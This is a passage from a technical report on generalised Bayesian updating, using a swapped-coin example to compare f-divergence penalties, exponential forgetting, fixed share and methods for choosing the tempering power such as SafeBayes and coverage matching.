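| x log x | KL | c × exp(−α × loss) | 2 in 10^15 | 10^−147 |
| (1 − √x)² | Hellinger | 1/(c + α × loss)² | 0.04% | 4 in a million |
| −log x | reverse KL | 1/(c + α × loss) | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| x² − 1 | chi-squared | (c − α × loss)/2, or 0 if that is negative | 0 | 0 |

The penalties differ in how strongly they penalise weights close to zero. As x approaches zero, −log x grows without limit and becomes very steep, so the agent leaves a substantial weight on B. After 100 flips, B's total loss is 33.9 higher than A's. The weights are 0.5/z for A and 0.5/(z + 33.9) for B. They sum to one when z is 0.507, which gives A 98.5% and B 1.5%.

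The chi-squared penalty has zero slope at x = 0, so it doesn't stop the weight from reaching zero. With equal priors, A's weight exceeds B's by a quarter of the difference in their losses. B's weight reaches zero once that difference is 4, after about 12 flips of coin A.

B can regain a positive weight if later flips bring the difference in losses back below 4, because the agent calculates the weights from the original prior and the full record each time. If the agent instead used the previous weights as the new prior, B's weight would stay at zero.

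With any penalty other than KL, an agent has to choose between calculating the weights from all the data together and updating after each observation, because the two can give different results. With the reverse KL penalty at α = 1, for example, calculating the weights from two heads together gives A 78.6%, but updating after each head gives it 81.2%. An agent who uses another penalty therefore loses the agreement that Bissiri and colleagues used to single out KL.

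*Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* (Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues, 2026) proves that changing the penalty is equivalent to keeping it and transforming the loss. For example, the reverse KL penalty gives the same weights as a KL penalty with the loss replaced by log(c + α × loss). The logarithm flattens large losses, so the rule behaves like a power posterior whose power shrinks as evidence accumulates. B's 1.5% after 100 flips corresponds to a power of 0.12, and its 0.15% after 1,000 flips corresponds to 0.02.

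### Losses with no known upper limit

Alquier wanted regret bounds that do not require a limit on the losses. The agent's loss is the average of the hypotheses' losses under the current weights. Alquier's bound for the KL penalty requires every loss to be at most some number L, while the bound for the chi-squared penalty only requires the prior-weighted average of the squared losses to be at most L² for each observation. A few hypotheses can therefore have very large losses if their prior weights are small enough.

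The price is a much stronger dependence on the prior. In the KL bound, the penalty for competing with a single hypothesis is log(1/prior weight). In the chi-squared bound, it is 1/prior weight − 1. If the agent chooses the best rate for each bound, the regret bounds are

KL: 2L × √(n × log(1/prior weight))

chi-squared: L × √(2n × (1/prior weight − 1))

With a prior weight of one half, these are 1.67L√n and 1.41L√n, so the chi-squared penalty gives the slightly smaller value. With a prior weight of one in a million, they are 7.4L√n and 1,414L√n. The chi-squared penalty is therefore much less attractive for long lists of hypotheses.

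Alquier gives an example in which the agent predicts a series of numbers between −C and C, with squared error as the loss. With the KL penalty and a uniform prior on that range, the regret is at most about 4C²√(n log n), but the agent has to know C. With the chi-squared penalty and a heavy-tailed prior, the agent doesn't need to know C, but the bound rises to order n^(2/3). Alquier then combines the two methods by having the agent run the KL version on wider and wider ranges and use the chi-squared penalty to weight the results. This brings the dependence on n back to √(n log n).

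Alquier's theorem covers KL and chi-squared, but not reverse KL as written in the table, because the definition requires φ to be bounded below and −log x decreases without limit as x grows. Adding x − 1 to φ makes it bounded below without changing the penalty, because the weights sum to one. But the bound against a single hypothesis is then infinite, because all the other hypotheses would have zero weight, and −log x is infinite at zero.

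### Which rules guarantee a positive weight

*Equivalence of Empirical Risk Minimization to Regularization on the Family of f-Divergences* (Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition that also covers reverse KL. If φ is smooth and strictly convex, and some constant makes the weights given by the formula all positive and sum to one, then those weights are the unique solution. Every hypothesis with a positive prior weight then keeps a positive weight, while any with a prior weight of zero stays at zero.

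The condition holds at every learning rate α for KL and Hellinger, and for reverse KL on a finite set of hypotheses. On a continuous set, reverse KL can violate it. Daunas and colleagues give an example in which the prior puts very little weight near the best value, and the formula cannot make the weights sum to one if α is above 2. The chi-squared penalty violates the condition whenever a hypothesis's total loss exceeds the prior average by more than 2/α. The 2026 paper calls it an open problem whether a solution exists when the condition fails, but for chi-squared, Alquier's formula provides one by setting negative weights to zero.

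All of this assumes finite losses, but C has infinite log-loss on an observation to which it gave probability zero. Under KL, Hellinger and chi-squared, the agent must then reduce C's weight to zero. Under reverse KL, a weight of zero also has an infinite penalty, so the total is infinite for every choice of weights and the minimisation has no solution. Alquier's bound for unbounded losses doesn't help, because the prior average of the squared losses is also infinite.

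Soft-Bayes avoids the problem by using the ratio r instead of the hypothesis's log-loss. If an observation has probability zero under a hypothesis, r is zero, while the log-loss is infinite. The same change fixes the reverse KL penalty. If the agent replaces each hypothesis's loss with −r, such an observation adds nothing to the hypothesis's score, and the formula keeps every weight positive.

Orseau and colleagues report that this combination also has a regret bound that doesn't depend on how badly any hypothesis forecasts. The bound is of order √(nk log(n/k)), slightly worse than Soft-Bayes's, and each update takes longer to compute. A related method applies the same penalty to the log-loss of the agent's mixed forecast, without replacing that loss by −r. Van Erven and others conjectured that this method achieves the best possible regret, but *Data-Dependent Bounds for Online Portfolio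 Selection Without Lipschitzness and Smoothness* (2023) reports that later work refuted this. Soft-Bayes is the simpler choice for an agent who mainly wants to protect hypotheses from observations to which they gave zero probability.

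## What happens when the world changes?

Suppose again that somebody swaps coin A for coin B after 100 flips with 70 heads. As the first section showed, counting each flip as a tenth of a flip does not shorten the 100 or so flips that Bayes' rule needs to return to even odds. With equal priors, the same is true of any power that the agent applies to the whole record, including 1/√n and the coarsened posterior's c/(c + n), because multiplying the log-odds by a positive number can't change their sign. If the prior favours A, a low power makes the recovery slower, because it shrinks the weight of the flips but not of the prior. For an agent who started out 90% sure of A, the prior log-odds of 2.2 add about 6 flips to the recovery at power 1 and about 65 at power 0.1.

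Soft-Bayes recovers faster, in roughly 45 flips at a rate of 0.1, because it left B with 13% of the weight. To recover much faster still, the agent has to either gradually discount old evidence or limit how far B's weight can fall.

### Letting old evidence fade

In exponential forgetting, the agent raises the previous posterior to a power λ below 1 before each update, rescales it, and then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation at full strength. In terms of log-odds,

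new log-odds = λ × old log-odds + log-likelihood ratio of the latest flip

With a forgetting factor λ of 0.95, a head contributes 0.847 when it arrives, 0.51 ten flips later and 0.30 after twenty. The weights on past flips are 1, λ, λ² and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.95, the agent therefore has an effective memory of 20 flips, however long the record gets.

While the coin is of type A, the log-odds settle around 0.339 × 20, or 6.8, instead of growing without limit. This gives B a typical weight of 0.1%. After the swap, the log-odds move toward −6.8, with each flip closing 5% of the remaining gap on average. They reach zero when half the gap is closed, which takes log 2 ÷ (−log 0.95), or about 14 flips.

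That number depends only on λ, and it would be about the same if coin A had lasted for 1,000 flips. A longer memory makes recovery slower, and at λ = 0.99 recovery takes about 69 flips after a long run of A.

Tempering the posterior at a constant rate goes back at least to a 1993 paper by Kulhavý and Zarrop, which Li, Boyd and colleagues (2020) cite in *Detecting and Adapting to Irregular Distribution Shifts in Bayesian Online Learning*. In *Online Bayesian changepoint detection for network Poisson processes with community structure*, Corneck, Cohen and colleagues (2024) also flattened each posterior before using it as the next prior, to help detect changes in how groups of connected points interact. On records from London's bicycle-hire scheme for 2019 and 2020, their method detected changes related to holidays and lockdowns.

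### What happens to the prior

Tempering the whole posterior makes the prior fade along with the data. If an agent starts out 99% sure of B, the prior contributes −4.6 to the log-odds at first but only about −0.5 after 45 flips. The agent could instead discount only the past likelihoods and keep the prior at full strength, as Nassar, Brennan and colleagues (2022) do when they write exponential forgetting in *BAM*. The prior then always contributes −4.6, so even a very long run of flips of coin A leaves the log-odds around 2.2 instead of 6.8.

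The difference also matters when the agent is estimating a number. Raising a normal posterior to the power λ doesn't change its mean but divides its variance by λ. For a single update, this is the same as assuming that the true value has just taken a random step whose variance is (1/λ − 1) times the current posterior variance. If the agent keeps tempering while no informative data arrive, the variance grows without limit, and the agent can end up less certain than it was before it saw any data.

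"Back-to-prior" forgetting avoids this by blending the posterior with the prior. *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes* (2026) gives the formula. For a prior centred on zero, the agent multiplies the posterior mean by √λ and sets the new variance to λ times the posterior variance plus (1 − λ) times the prior variance. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the posterior has mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.3. With λ = 0.5, plain tempering gives a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.42, while back-to-prior forgetting gives 1.41 and 0.74. If the agent keeps forgetting this way without new data, its beliefs return to the prior.

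Galashov, Titsias and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset*, use the same formula to pull a neural network's parameters partway back to their starting distribution. They estimate how much to forget by looking for the value that makes the newest observations most probable.

### What forgetting costs when nothing changes

If the coin stays type A for good, a forgetful agent keeps having doubts that a Bayesian would lose. At λ = 0.95, its log-odds fluctuate around 6.8 with a standard deviation of 2.5. It is less than 99% sure of A about a fifth of the time, and it favours B on about one flip in 200. These doubts add roughly 1.5 to its log-loss every 1,000 flips, for as long as the flipping continues. The Bayesian's doubts add about 0.7 in total.

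That is a small loss, because A and B are easy to tell apart. Twenty flips give much less evidence for distinguishing similar coins. If the alternative is a fair coin, the log-odds for A settle around 1.6, so the fair coin permanently keeps a typical weight of 16%. A 65% coin keeps 47%, so the agent never learns to tell it from A.

Long lists of hypotheses cause the same problem. Suppose the list contains A and 19,999 copies of B. The log-odds of 6.8 mean that A gets about 880 times as much weight as each copy, but this is typically only 4% of the total. To give A more weight than all the copies combined, the agent would need a memory of more than about 29 flips.

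If the list of hypotheses contains every possible bias, forgetting keeps the estimate from converging. At λ = 0.95, the estimated share of heads keeps varying with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. With ordinary Bayesian updating, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 points after 1,000 flips.

An agent could try to avoid these problems by learning λ from the data. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) shows this working well in an example with a change at the thousandth observation. The factor stays close to 1 before the change, drops soon after it and then recovers. But *Online Spectral Density Estimation* (2025) reports that its adaptive factors averaged about 0.9 even when nothing was changing. This gave a memory of only about ten observations, which made the estimates noisier than necessary. The remedy was a prior on λ centred on about 0.999, which made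 the factor much steadier but still let it drop suddenly at a real change.

### Forgetting only after a change

Li and colleagues keep Bayes' rule for ordinary times and temper the posterior only when the data suggest that something has changed. Before each update, the agent considers two possible priors. One is the previous posterior as it stands, and the other is the previous posterior raised to a power β. The agent compares how probable each prior makes the new data:

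log-odds of a change = log(probability of the data with the tempered prior ÷ probability with the untempered prior) + prior log-odds of a change

The simplest version, greedy search, keeps only the more probable option after each flip. This can fail with the swapped coin. After 100 flips the log-odds of A are 33.9, and tempering at β = 0.1 reduces them to 3.4, which gives B a probability of 3%. The probability of tails on the next flip is then 30.0% under the untempered prior and 31.3% under the tempered one, so a single tail is hardly any evidence of a change. If the agent thinks that changes happen on 1% of flips, it will decide against a change after every flip and keep behaving like a plain Bayesian.

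Li and colleagues solve this with beam search, in which the agent tracks several histories at once and drops the least probable ones. If a history with a change just after the hundredth flip survives, evidence for it can build up. After about 24 flips of coin B, it becomes more probable than the history with no change, even though it started at odds of 99 to 1 against. In one of their own simulations, a history with two changes also overtook an initially more probable one with a single change.

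The table compares the method's results on several kinds of real data with those of a learner that tempers at a constant rate and of one that never forgets. The first three rows give the average error, so lower is better, and the last two give the percentage of pictures classified correctly.

| Data | Tempering after detected changes | Constant tempering | No forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices in two Australian states | 7.3 | 13.4 | 16.6 |
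| Chemical sensors that drift over 36 months | 10.5 | 11.4 | 24.9 |
| Features of malicious software over 44 months | 11.6 | 11.7 | 13.3 |
| Photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) | 69.2% | 69.8% | 66.7% |
| Photographs of house numbers (SVHN) | 89.6% | 89.9% | 88.7% |

Some kind of forgetting helped on every data set, but detecting the changes made a large difference only for electricity prices. For those prices, constant tempering did slightly worse than a learner that started afresh with every record, which had an error of 12.5. On the photographs, constant tempering did as well as detection. Li and colleagues had created the changes in the photographs by rotating, shifting and rescaling them all every few batches. They suspect constant forgetting did well because these changes came at fairly regular intervals.

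The method also dates the changes. When Li and colleagues applied it to a century of books, it detected a change in 1945 in the meaning of "atom", from a word about elements to one about nuclear weapons and power.

The agent still has to choose β. In data on the movements of basketball players, a β closer to 1 led the agent to detect more changes but erase less of what it had learned at each one. Li and colleagues found that the choice was not critical, since one strong adjustment and a series of weak ones produced the same result. Nassar and colleagues object that the method can increase the agent's uncertainty only by an amount fixed in advance, whatever the size of the change.

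*Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) describes this kind of rule alongside others, including one that resets fully to the prior when a change has probably just happened. A full reset makes sense if the new conditions are unrelated to the old ones, but it discards useful knowledge if they are similar.

*ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) applies change-triggered tempering to robots. The program predicts how a machine will move, and multiplies the precision of its beliefs (one divided by the variance) by β² when a change looks likely. Like Li and colleagues' method, it tracks several possible histories at once. Yadav, Das and colleagues prove that its regret against the best model that changes only at certain moments grows with the logarithm of time and in proportion to the number of changes. In tests on real quadrotors that dropped a swinging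 load in mid-flight, the program recovered faster and followed the planned path more accurately than the other learning methods they tried.

### Returning weight to every hypothesis

Fixed share, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced in the 1990s, leaves the evidence alone and limits how small a weight can get. After each Bayesian update, the agent takes a fraction s of the total weight and divides it equally among all N hypotheses:

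new weight = (1 − s) × Bayesian weight + s/N

No weight can then fall below s/N. In *Fixed Share Forecaster*, Abernethy explains that this floor lets a hypothesis recover easily once it starts to forecast well. With two coins and s = 0.01, the floor is 0.5%, so the log-odds of A can never exceed 5.3. Bayes' rule alone would need about 16 flips of coin B to bring them back to zero. Fixed share typically takes about 10, because B's weight is usually somewhat above the floor and each update adds a little more.

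The floor also protects a hypothesis when something happens that should be impossible under it. If the list contains A, B and the two-headed coin C, the first tail reduces C's weight to zero, and the share immediately raises it to 0.33%. Forgetting can't do this, because zero raised to the power λ is still zero.

The floor is lower on a long list, but recovery time grows only logarithmically as the floor falls. With 20,000 hypotheses and s = 0.01, the floor is 1 in 2 million. If the new best hypothesis beats the old one by 0.339 per flip, it would need about 43 flips of Bayes' rule to recover from that floor. Fixed share also works well on the list of A and 19,999 copies of B, where forgetting gave A only 4%. The copies receive nearly all of the shared weight but lose it again quickly, and A typically keeps about 97%.

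The agent could instead raise any weight that falls below a minimum, as in the update with a 1% floor at the start of the report. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) proves almost the same regret bounds for this method as for sharing, with a slight advantage for sharing. It also extends the bounds to gradual change, where they depend on how much weight the comparison forecaster moves in total. Moving 1% from A to B on each of 100 rounds therefore raises the bound about as much as one sudden switch.

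### Exact Bayesian updating for a coin that may be swapped

Fixed share is Bayes' rule applied to a different list of hypotheses, though it looks like a correction to the rule. The agent considers every possible sequence of coins, such as A for the first 100 flips and B for the next 100, instead of the two hypotheses "the coin is A" and "the coin is B". There are 2^200 possible sequences for 200 flips, or about 10^60.

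The prior over sequences has to favour staying with the same coin. Abernethy shows that if every sequence gets the same prior weight, knowing which coin produced the last flip doesn't help predict which coin will produce the next one. The weights then stay equal for ever, and the agent learns nothing.

Suppose instead that the agent expects a swap before each new flip with probability α. If there is a swap, each of the other N − 1 hypotheses is equally likely to be next. (Here α is a probability of switching, not a power.) Let b be the Bayesian weight of a hypothesis after the latest flip. The hypothesis can be in force for the next flip either because it was in force already and stayed, or because another one was in force and gave way to it:

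weight for the next flip = (1 − α) × b + α/(N − 1) × (1 − b)

Collecting the terms in b gives exactly the fixed-share formula, with s = αN/(N − 1). The agent can therefore keep one weight per hypothesis instead of listing the sequences, because under this prior the next coin depends only on the current one. With two coins, s = 0.01 corresponds to α = 0.005, which means the agent believes somebody swaps the coin once in 200 flips on average.

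In *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, Koolen and de Rooij present fixed share as one of a family of priors over sequences. They warn against reading the prior too literally as a belief about which sequence is true, because forecasters normally predict the data rather than generate them. The mathematics holds whether or not the prior is read as a belief. If α is zero, the agent is back to ordinary Bayesian updating, and if s is 1, the weights never move from their starting values.

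A forgetful agent behaves as if swaps become rarer as it grows more confident. At λ = 0.95, tempering moves the weights as much as a 2% chance of a swap would when the log-odds are 1, but only as much as a 0.05% chance would when they are 6.8. This helps to explain why forgetting does less harm than fixed share while coin A stays in place.

### The regret bound

Because fixed share is Bayesian updating over sequences, the standard bound applies, and the regret against any one sequence is at most minus the logarithm of its prior weight. Koolen works this out. For n observations and a sequence with m switches, the bound is

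regret ≤ log N + m × log(N/s) + (n − 1 − m) × log(1/(1 − α))

The first term is the loss from finding the initial hypothesis. Each switch then adds log(N/s), which is the negative logarithm of the floor, and each step without a switch adds about α.

For the swapped coin, with n = 200, m = 1 and s = 0.01, the three terms are 0.7, 5.3 and 1.0. Fixed share therefore loses at most 7.0 more than a forecaster who knew when the swap would happen, whereas plain Bayes' rule lost about 34 more.

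The bound is lowest when α equals the actual rate of switching, m/(n − 1). With one swap in 200 flips, this rate is 0.005, so s = 0.01 is almost exactly the best choice here. In general, the agent won't know the rate. If the coin is never swapped again, the bound keeps growing because the agent still expects swaps, and it rises from 7.0 to about 56 by 10,000 flips.

Koolen and de Rooij describe two ways to avoid choosing a rate. One is to put a prior on α and learn it from the data. This adds only a term of order log n to the regret, but the computing time grows with the square of n. The other, the "switch distribution", lets the probability of switching fall roughly as 1/n and allows that switching may have stopped for good. Its regret depends on when the last switch happened, not on the length of the record. For a single swap after 100 flips, the bound is about 12 however long the flipping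 continues.

An agent who expects switches to become rarer reacts more slowly to a late one. If the coin stays type A for 10,000 flips before the swap, the switch distribution takes roughly 55 flips to return to even odds, compared with 10,000 under Bayes' rule.

Balsubramani (2026), in *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time*, recommends recomputing the weights from the original prior each time, with a learning rate that falls as it becomes clear how hard the data are to predict. But when the leading hypothesis keeps changing, a steadily falling rate follows it only with a delay. For that case, Balsubramani suggests updating from the current weights and choosing the rate afresh each round.

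### Deciding where the returned weight goes

Fixed share spreads the weight it redistributes equally, so each switch within a long list of N hypotheses adds an extra log N to the loss. If the agent can guess which hypothesis it will need next, it can reduce this extra loss.

Past performance can help the agent guess which forecaster will do well next, because conditions often come back. Bousquet and Warmuth designed their method for a best forecaster that keeps switching within a small pool. The agent mixes in its own earlier posteriors instead of equal weights. A forecaster that did well at some point has a high weight in one of those posteriors, so it can return quickly. In the regret bound, the full penalty for finding each member of the pool applies only once, and after that a switch adds only the logarithm of the pool's size. However, the penalty for the timing of the switches is doubled,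 so the method is worthwhile only if the same few forecasters return many times.

Nassar and colleagues' agent stores its old data. When a new batch arrives, the agent searches for the stored batches that best predict the new one and builds its prior from those alone. They tested this on a coin whose bias swung between 20% and 80%, with a full cycle every 100 rounds and 15 flips per round. Plain Bayes' rule settled on the average bias and became almost certain of it. A method that restarted from the prior after each detected change followed the bias with a slight delay. The agent with stored data followed it without that delay, and its uncertainty rose less when an earlier bias returned.

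In *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (Hu, 2026), after each round a neural network uses every forecaster's recent losses to set the learning rate, the fraction of weight to return, and how to divide that fraction. Hu trains the network on completed sequences, for which a program can work out the best forecaster to follow at each moment.

Hu's theorem replaces the log N term in the extra loss from a switch with −log q, where q is the share of the returned weight that goes to the forecaster needed next. With 1,024 forecasters, this term is 6.9 per switch if the weight is divided equally, and 0.7 if the network gives half of it to the right forecaster. Fixed share is the special case in which q is always 1/N.

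The improvement was smaller in Hu's simulations, which covered seven kinds of changing environment with 32 forecasters, 600 rounds and losses between 0 and 1. When the best forecaster switched abruptly, the average regret was 25.7 with no returned weight, 19.6 with fixed share and 18.9 with the network. Most of this gain came from returning any weight at all. The network had the lowest average regret in all seven environments, and its advantage over fixed share grew from about 2% with 64 forecasters to about 6% with 1,024.

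On household electricity use, the network's regret was 56.7% lower than that of fixed share. Fixed share was only about 4% better than returning no weight, while a hand-written rule for returning weight did nearly twice as well as fixed share. So when weight was returned, and to which forecasters, mattered a great deal for these data. But the result comes from a single run on one data set, and the network's advantage over the hand-written rule was smaller, at 18.8%.

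### The rules compared on the swapped coin

The table uses equal priors. The last column gives the expected extra log-loss, compared with always trusting A, if the coin is never swapped.

| Rule | Lowest possible weight for B | Flips to even odds after 100 flips of A | The same after 1,000 flips of A | Cost if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | no minimum | about 100 | about 1,000 | 0.7 in total |
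| Fixed power, α = 0.1 | no minimum | about 100 | about 1,000 | 2 in total |
| Forgetting, λ = 0.95 | 4 in 10^8 | about 14 | about 14 | about 1.5 per 1,000 flips |
| Fixed share, s = 0.01 | 0.5% | about 10 | about 10 | about 4 per 1,000 flips |

Forgetting keeps B's weight above a minimum only because a single flip can favour A by at most 7 to 3. Even an endless run of heads would take the log-odds no higher than 0.847 × 20, or 16.9. If a single observation could favour A by any amount, B's weight could get arbitrarily close to zero.

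For these two coins, forgetting and fixed share work about equally well, and the choice between them depends on how often the agent expects a swap. Fixed share is better when the list of hypotheses is long, or when some hypotheses assign zero probability to some observations. Forgetting is often more convenient for estimating continuous quantities, since it only requires widening a distribution.

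### Changes that no hypothesis on the list describes

So far the change has only altered the ranking of the hypotheses, because B was on the list from the start. Suppose somebody instead swaps coin A for a fair coin, and the agent still considers only A and B.

The two hypotheses are now equally wrong, so a Bayesian agent's log-odds can fall from 33.9 only by chance. In half of all runs, hypothesis A remains the more probable one for more than 3,500 flips.

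Forgetting removes the old lead, but the agent has no right answer to find. At λ = 0.95, the log-odds wander around zero with a standard deviation of 2.7, and the agent is more than 90% sure of one coin or the other on about two flips in five. Its extra loss over somebody who always says 50% is about half the Bayesian's. Under fixed share, the log-odds wander in a similar way.

If the new coin lands heads 90% of the time, neither method helps. A is still the closer of the two hypotheses, so every rule in the table still gives it most of the weight. The forecast stays at or below 70%, and the agent loses at least 0.116 more per flip than one that knows the true rate.

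A longer list would solve both problems. If it included every possible bias, a forgetful agent at λ = 0.95 would move its estimate halfway to the new rate in about 14 flips. Li and colleagues' models can similarly follow many different changes, because the coefficients of a regression can take any value. But even that list would leave some changes out. If the new coin alternated strictly between heads and tails, no single bias would describe it. The best forecast from the list would be 50%, which loses 0.69 on every flip, while somebody who had noticed the pattern would lose nothing.

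## How should the power be chosen?

The best power depends on what the posterior will be used for. A power that makes 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time can be very different from the power that gives the best forecasts on the same data. Published methods often give different powers largely because they were designed for different goals.

### Why a prior on the power does not work

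The usual Bayesian treatment of an unknown quantity, giving it a prior and updating on the data, works badly for the power. Suppose an agent gives equal prior weight to powers of 0, 0.5 and 1, and multiplies each weight by the tempered likelihood of the flips. Any sequence of flips has a probability below one under coins A and B, and raising such a number to a smaller power makes it larger. Power 0 turns every likelihood into one, so it always ends up with the most weight. After 70 heads in 100 flips, it has more than 10^13 times the weight of power 0.5, and the agent concludes that it should ignore the data. With continuous measurements, the result can even depend on the units, because recording distances in kilometres instead of metres makes every probability density a thousand times higher.

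The agent could rescale the tempered probabilities so that they sum to one for each hypothesis. This replaces A and B with the softened coins described earlier, and the power now describes how biased the coins are. If 60% of flips are heads, a power of about 0.48 fits the data best, because it turns A into a 60% coin. This model is sensible, but the agent is now applying plain Bayes' rule to a longer list of hypotheses, and that list may be wrong too. Lee, Liu and Nicholls say in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) that learning the power from a rescaled likelihood is not justified.

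A third approach is to choose the power whose forecasts have had the lowest total log-loss. Grünwald and van Ommen tried this on their regression with too many easy points, and it picked a power close to 1, which did not fix the problem. They also tested empirical Bayes, a standard method that picks the setting under which the data as a whole are most probable. It was the best method when the model was right, but failed with the easy points. Both methods favour a posterior that mixes bad hypotheses into a good forecast, which was the problem in the regression.

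### Learning the power from held-out data

Lee and colleagues do put a prior on the power, but they update it on a calibration set that is separate from the training set used to compute the power posterior. They propose two scores for judging each power. The score for estimation is the joint probability that the power posterior gives to the calibration set. The score for prediction is the sum of the log-losses on the individual calibration observations, without updating the posterior between them.

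The two scores can favour very different powers. Suppose an agent considers only A and B, and the training and calibration sets each contain 60 heads in 100 flips. A makes the calibration set about 23 million times as probable as B does, so the joint score always improves as a higher power gives A more weight. The prediction score is best when the agent forecasts 60% heads, which requires a weight of 75% on A and a power of only 0.065. Both choices are reasonable, because A is the better hypothesis but its own forecast is less accurate than the 60% forecast the agent gets by keeping some weight on B.

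### SafeBayes

Grünwald introduced SafeBayes in 2012 to find a power at which the posterior settles on hypotheses that are good individually.

1. Choose a grid of powers from 1 downwards. Grünwald and van Ommen used 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on, down to 1/256.
2. For each power, go through the observations in order. Before each one, compute the power posterior from the observations so far.
3. Find the log-loss of every hypothesis on the next observation, and average these losses using the posterior weights.
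4. Add up the averages over the whole record, and choose the power with the smallest total.

The third step distinguishes SafeBayes from scoring the agent's own forecasts. SafeBayes gives an equal mixture of A and B a loss of 0.780 on the next flip, which is the average of the two coins' losses, instead of the 0.693 loss of the mixture's own forecast. It therefore gives a mixture no credit for forecasting better than its members. In the regression, this scoring rule lowered the best power from nearly 1 to about 0.4.

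Grünwald proved that SafeBayes leads to the best hypothesis on the list under two main conditions. The prior must give enough weight to hypotheses near the best one, and there must be a limit on how strongly a single observation can favour one hypothesis over another. The theorem applies to the average of the posteriors from every stage of the record, not to the final posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that the averaging is needed only for the proof, and in their experiments the final posterior did about as well as the average.

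SafeBayes loses little predictive accuracy when the model is right. In a ridge regression with coefficients drawn from the prior, it usually chose a power of 1/2 or 1/4 and predicted only slightly worse than plain Bayes' rule. When the true coefficients were much smaller than the prior suggested, it predicted better than plain Bayes' rule.

SafeBayes does not help with every wrong model. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, A has a lower expected loss than B, so SafeBayes tends to choose power 1, which moves weight to A fastest, and the forecast ends up at 70%. If the coin is fair, A and B both have an expected loss of 0.780. Every power then has the same expected total loss, so the one SafeBayes chooses depends on chance.

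### Matching the width of the posterior

Other methods try to choose a power that gives the posterior the right width. In an earlier example, the second instrument's readings had a variance of 4, but the agent assumed 1. With that instrument alone, a power of 0.25, the assumed variance divided by the real one, raised the coverage of the agent's 95% intervals from 67% to 95%. The agent doesn't know the real variance, so it has to estimate the power from the data.

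Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, describe three ways to do this. Holmes and Walker's method, from 2017, matches expected information. It measures how much an observation changes the slope of the log-density, squares that change and averages it over the prior. Tempering multiplies this quantity by α². The method chooses α so that the average gain from the real data equals the gain that plain Bayes' rule would expect if the best-fitting hypothesis were true:

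α = √(average gain expected under the model ÷ average gain from the real data)

For the instrument, if the prior is centred on the true value with variance v, the formula gives √((1 + v)/(4 + v)) rather than 0.25. This is 0.63 for v = 1 and 0.99 for v = 100, so the method hardly tempers when the prior is wide.

Lyddon, Holmes and Walker's 2019 method uses a bootstrap to estimate how much the best-fitting parameters would vary between data sets. The agent repeatedly reweights the observations at random and finds the parameters that best fit the reweighted data. It then chooses the power that gives the posterior the same Fisher information as the bootstrap results, as *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) explains. Fisher information measures how precisely a distribution specifies the parameters. For the instrument, the chosen power is 0.25.

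With several parameters, a single power has to be a compromise. In that example, the first instrument's variance really was 1, so its ideal power is 1, while the second's is 0.25. The formula averages the two to get 0.625. With that power, the first instrument's 95% intervals contain the true value 99% of the time and the second's 78%.

Syring and Martin's method, also from 2019, directly targets coverage, which is how often credible regions contain the true value. The agent creates many new data sets by drawing observations from the original data with repeats allowed, and computes a 95% credible region for each. It counts how many of these regions contain the estimate from the original data. If fewer than 95% do, it lowers the power, and if more do, it raises it. It repeats this in smaller and smaller steps until the power settles.

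This takes a lot of computing. Tanaka (2026), in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching*, needed a median of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 posterior fits for it, depending on the problem. Tanaka's own method usually needs two. It starts from a posterior at some trial power and measures how strongly the quantity of interest varies together with each observation's loss. These covariances show how much the posterior mean would move if the data changed slightly, which gives an estimate of its sampling variance. The agent then sets

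new power = trial power × posterior variance ÷ estimated sampling variance

For the instrument at a trial power of 1, the posterior variance is 1/n and the estimated sampling variance is close to 4/n, so the new power is about 0.25. In Tanaka's simulations, coverage was generally near 95%, though it was too low for quantile regression in small samples.

A user can also tune the power to make one particular estimate accurate. Alexopoulos and Demiris (2025), in *On robust Bayesian causal inference*, do this for the effect of a policy or treatment. They score each power by adding the squared error of the posterior mean, the width of the posterior interval, and a penalty if the interval misses the true effect. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance by which it misses. They prove that if the data are normal, as the model assumes, the expected score is lowest at power 1. This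 result is exact with a flat prior and known variance, and otherwise holds in large samples. To compute the score, the user needs either the true effect or a stand-in for it.

### Cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation removes each observation in turn, computes the power posterior from the rest, and scores that posterior's forecast of the removed observation. The score can be the log-loss of the whole forecast, known as Bayesian cross-validation, or the squared error of the posterior mean. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, squared error led to a good power, but log-loss "behaved terribly", again because mixtures of bad hypotheses can score well on it.

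The table shows the power each method would give for the single instrument, with a prior variance of 100 and a large number n of readings.

| Method | Power it chooses | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | 1 | 67% |
| Holmes and Walker | about 0.99 | 68% |
| Lyddon, Holmes and Walker | 0.25 | 95% |
| Syring and Martin | 0.25 | 95% |
| Cross-validation, log-loss | about 1/(3n) | nearly 100% |
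| Cross-validation, squared error | almost no preference | depends on the power |

SafeBayes selects a power of 1 because the power hardly affects the posterior mean here, and a narrower posterior has a lower average loss. Log-loss cross-validation selects a tiny power because the best forecast has a variance of 4. The model's noise accounts for 1 of that, so the posterior must have a variance of 3, however many readings there are. The forecasts are then good, but the agent has learned almost nothing about the quantity it is measuring.

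### Wu and Martin's comparison

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with the three width-matching methods they describe, mainly on coverage. They first simulated a normal model with the wrong variance, as in the instrument example. All four methods did well when the error in the variance was small. As the error grew, coverage fell quickly for SafeBayes and for Holmes and Walker's method but stayed at 95% for the other two.

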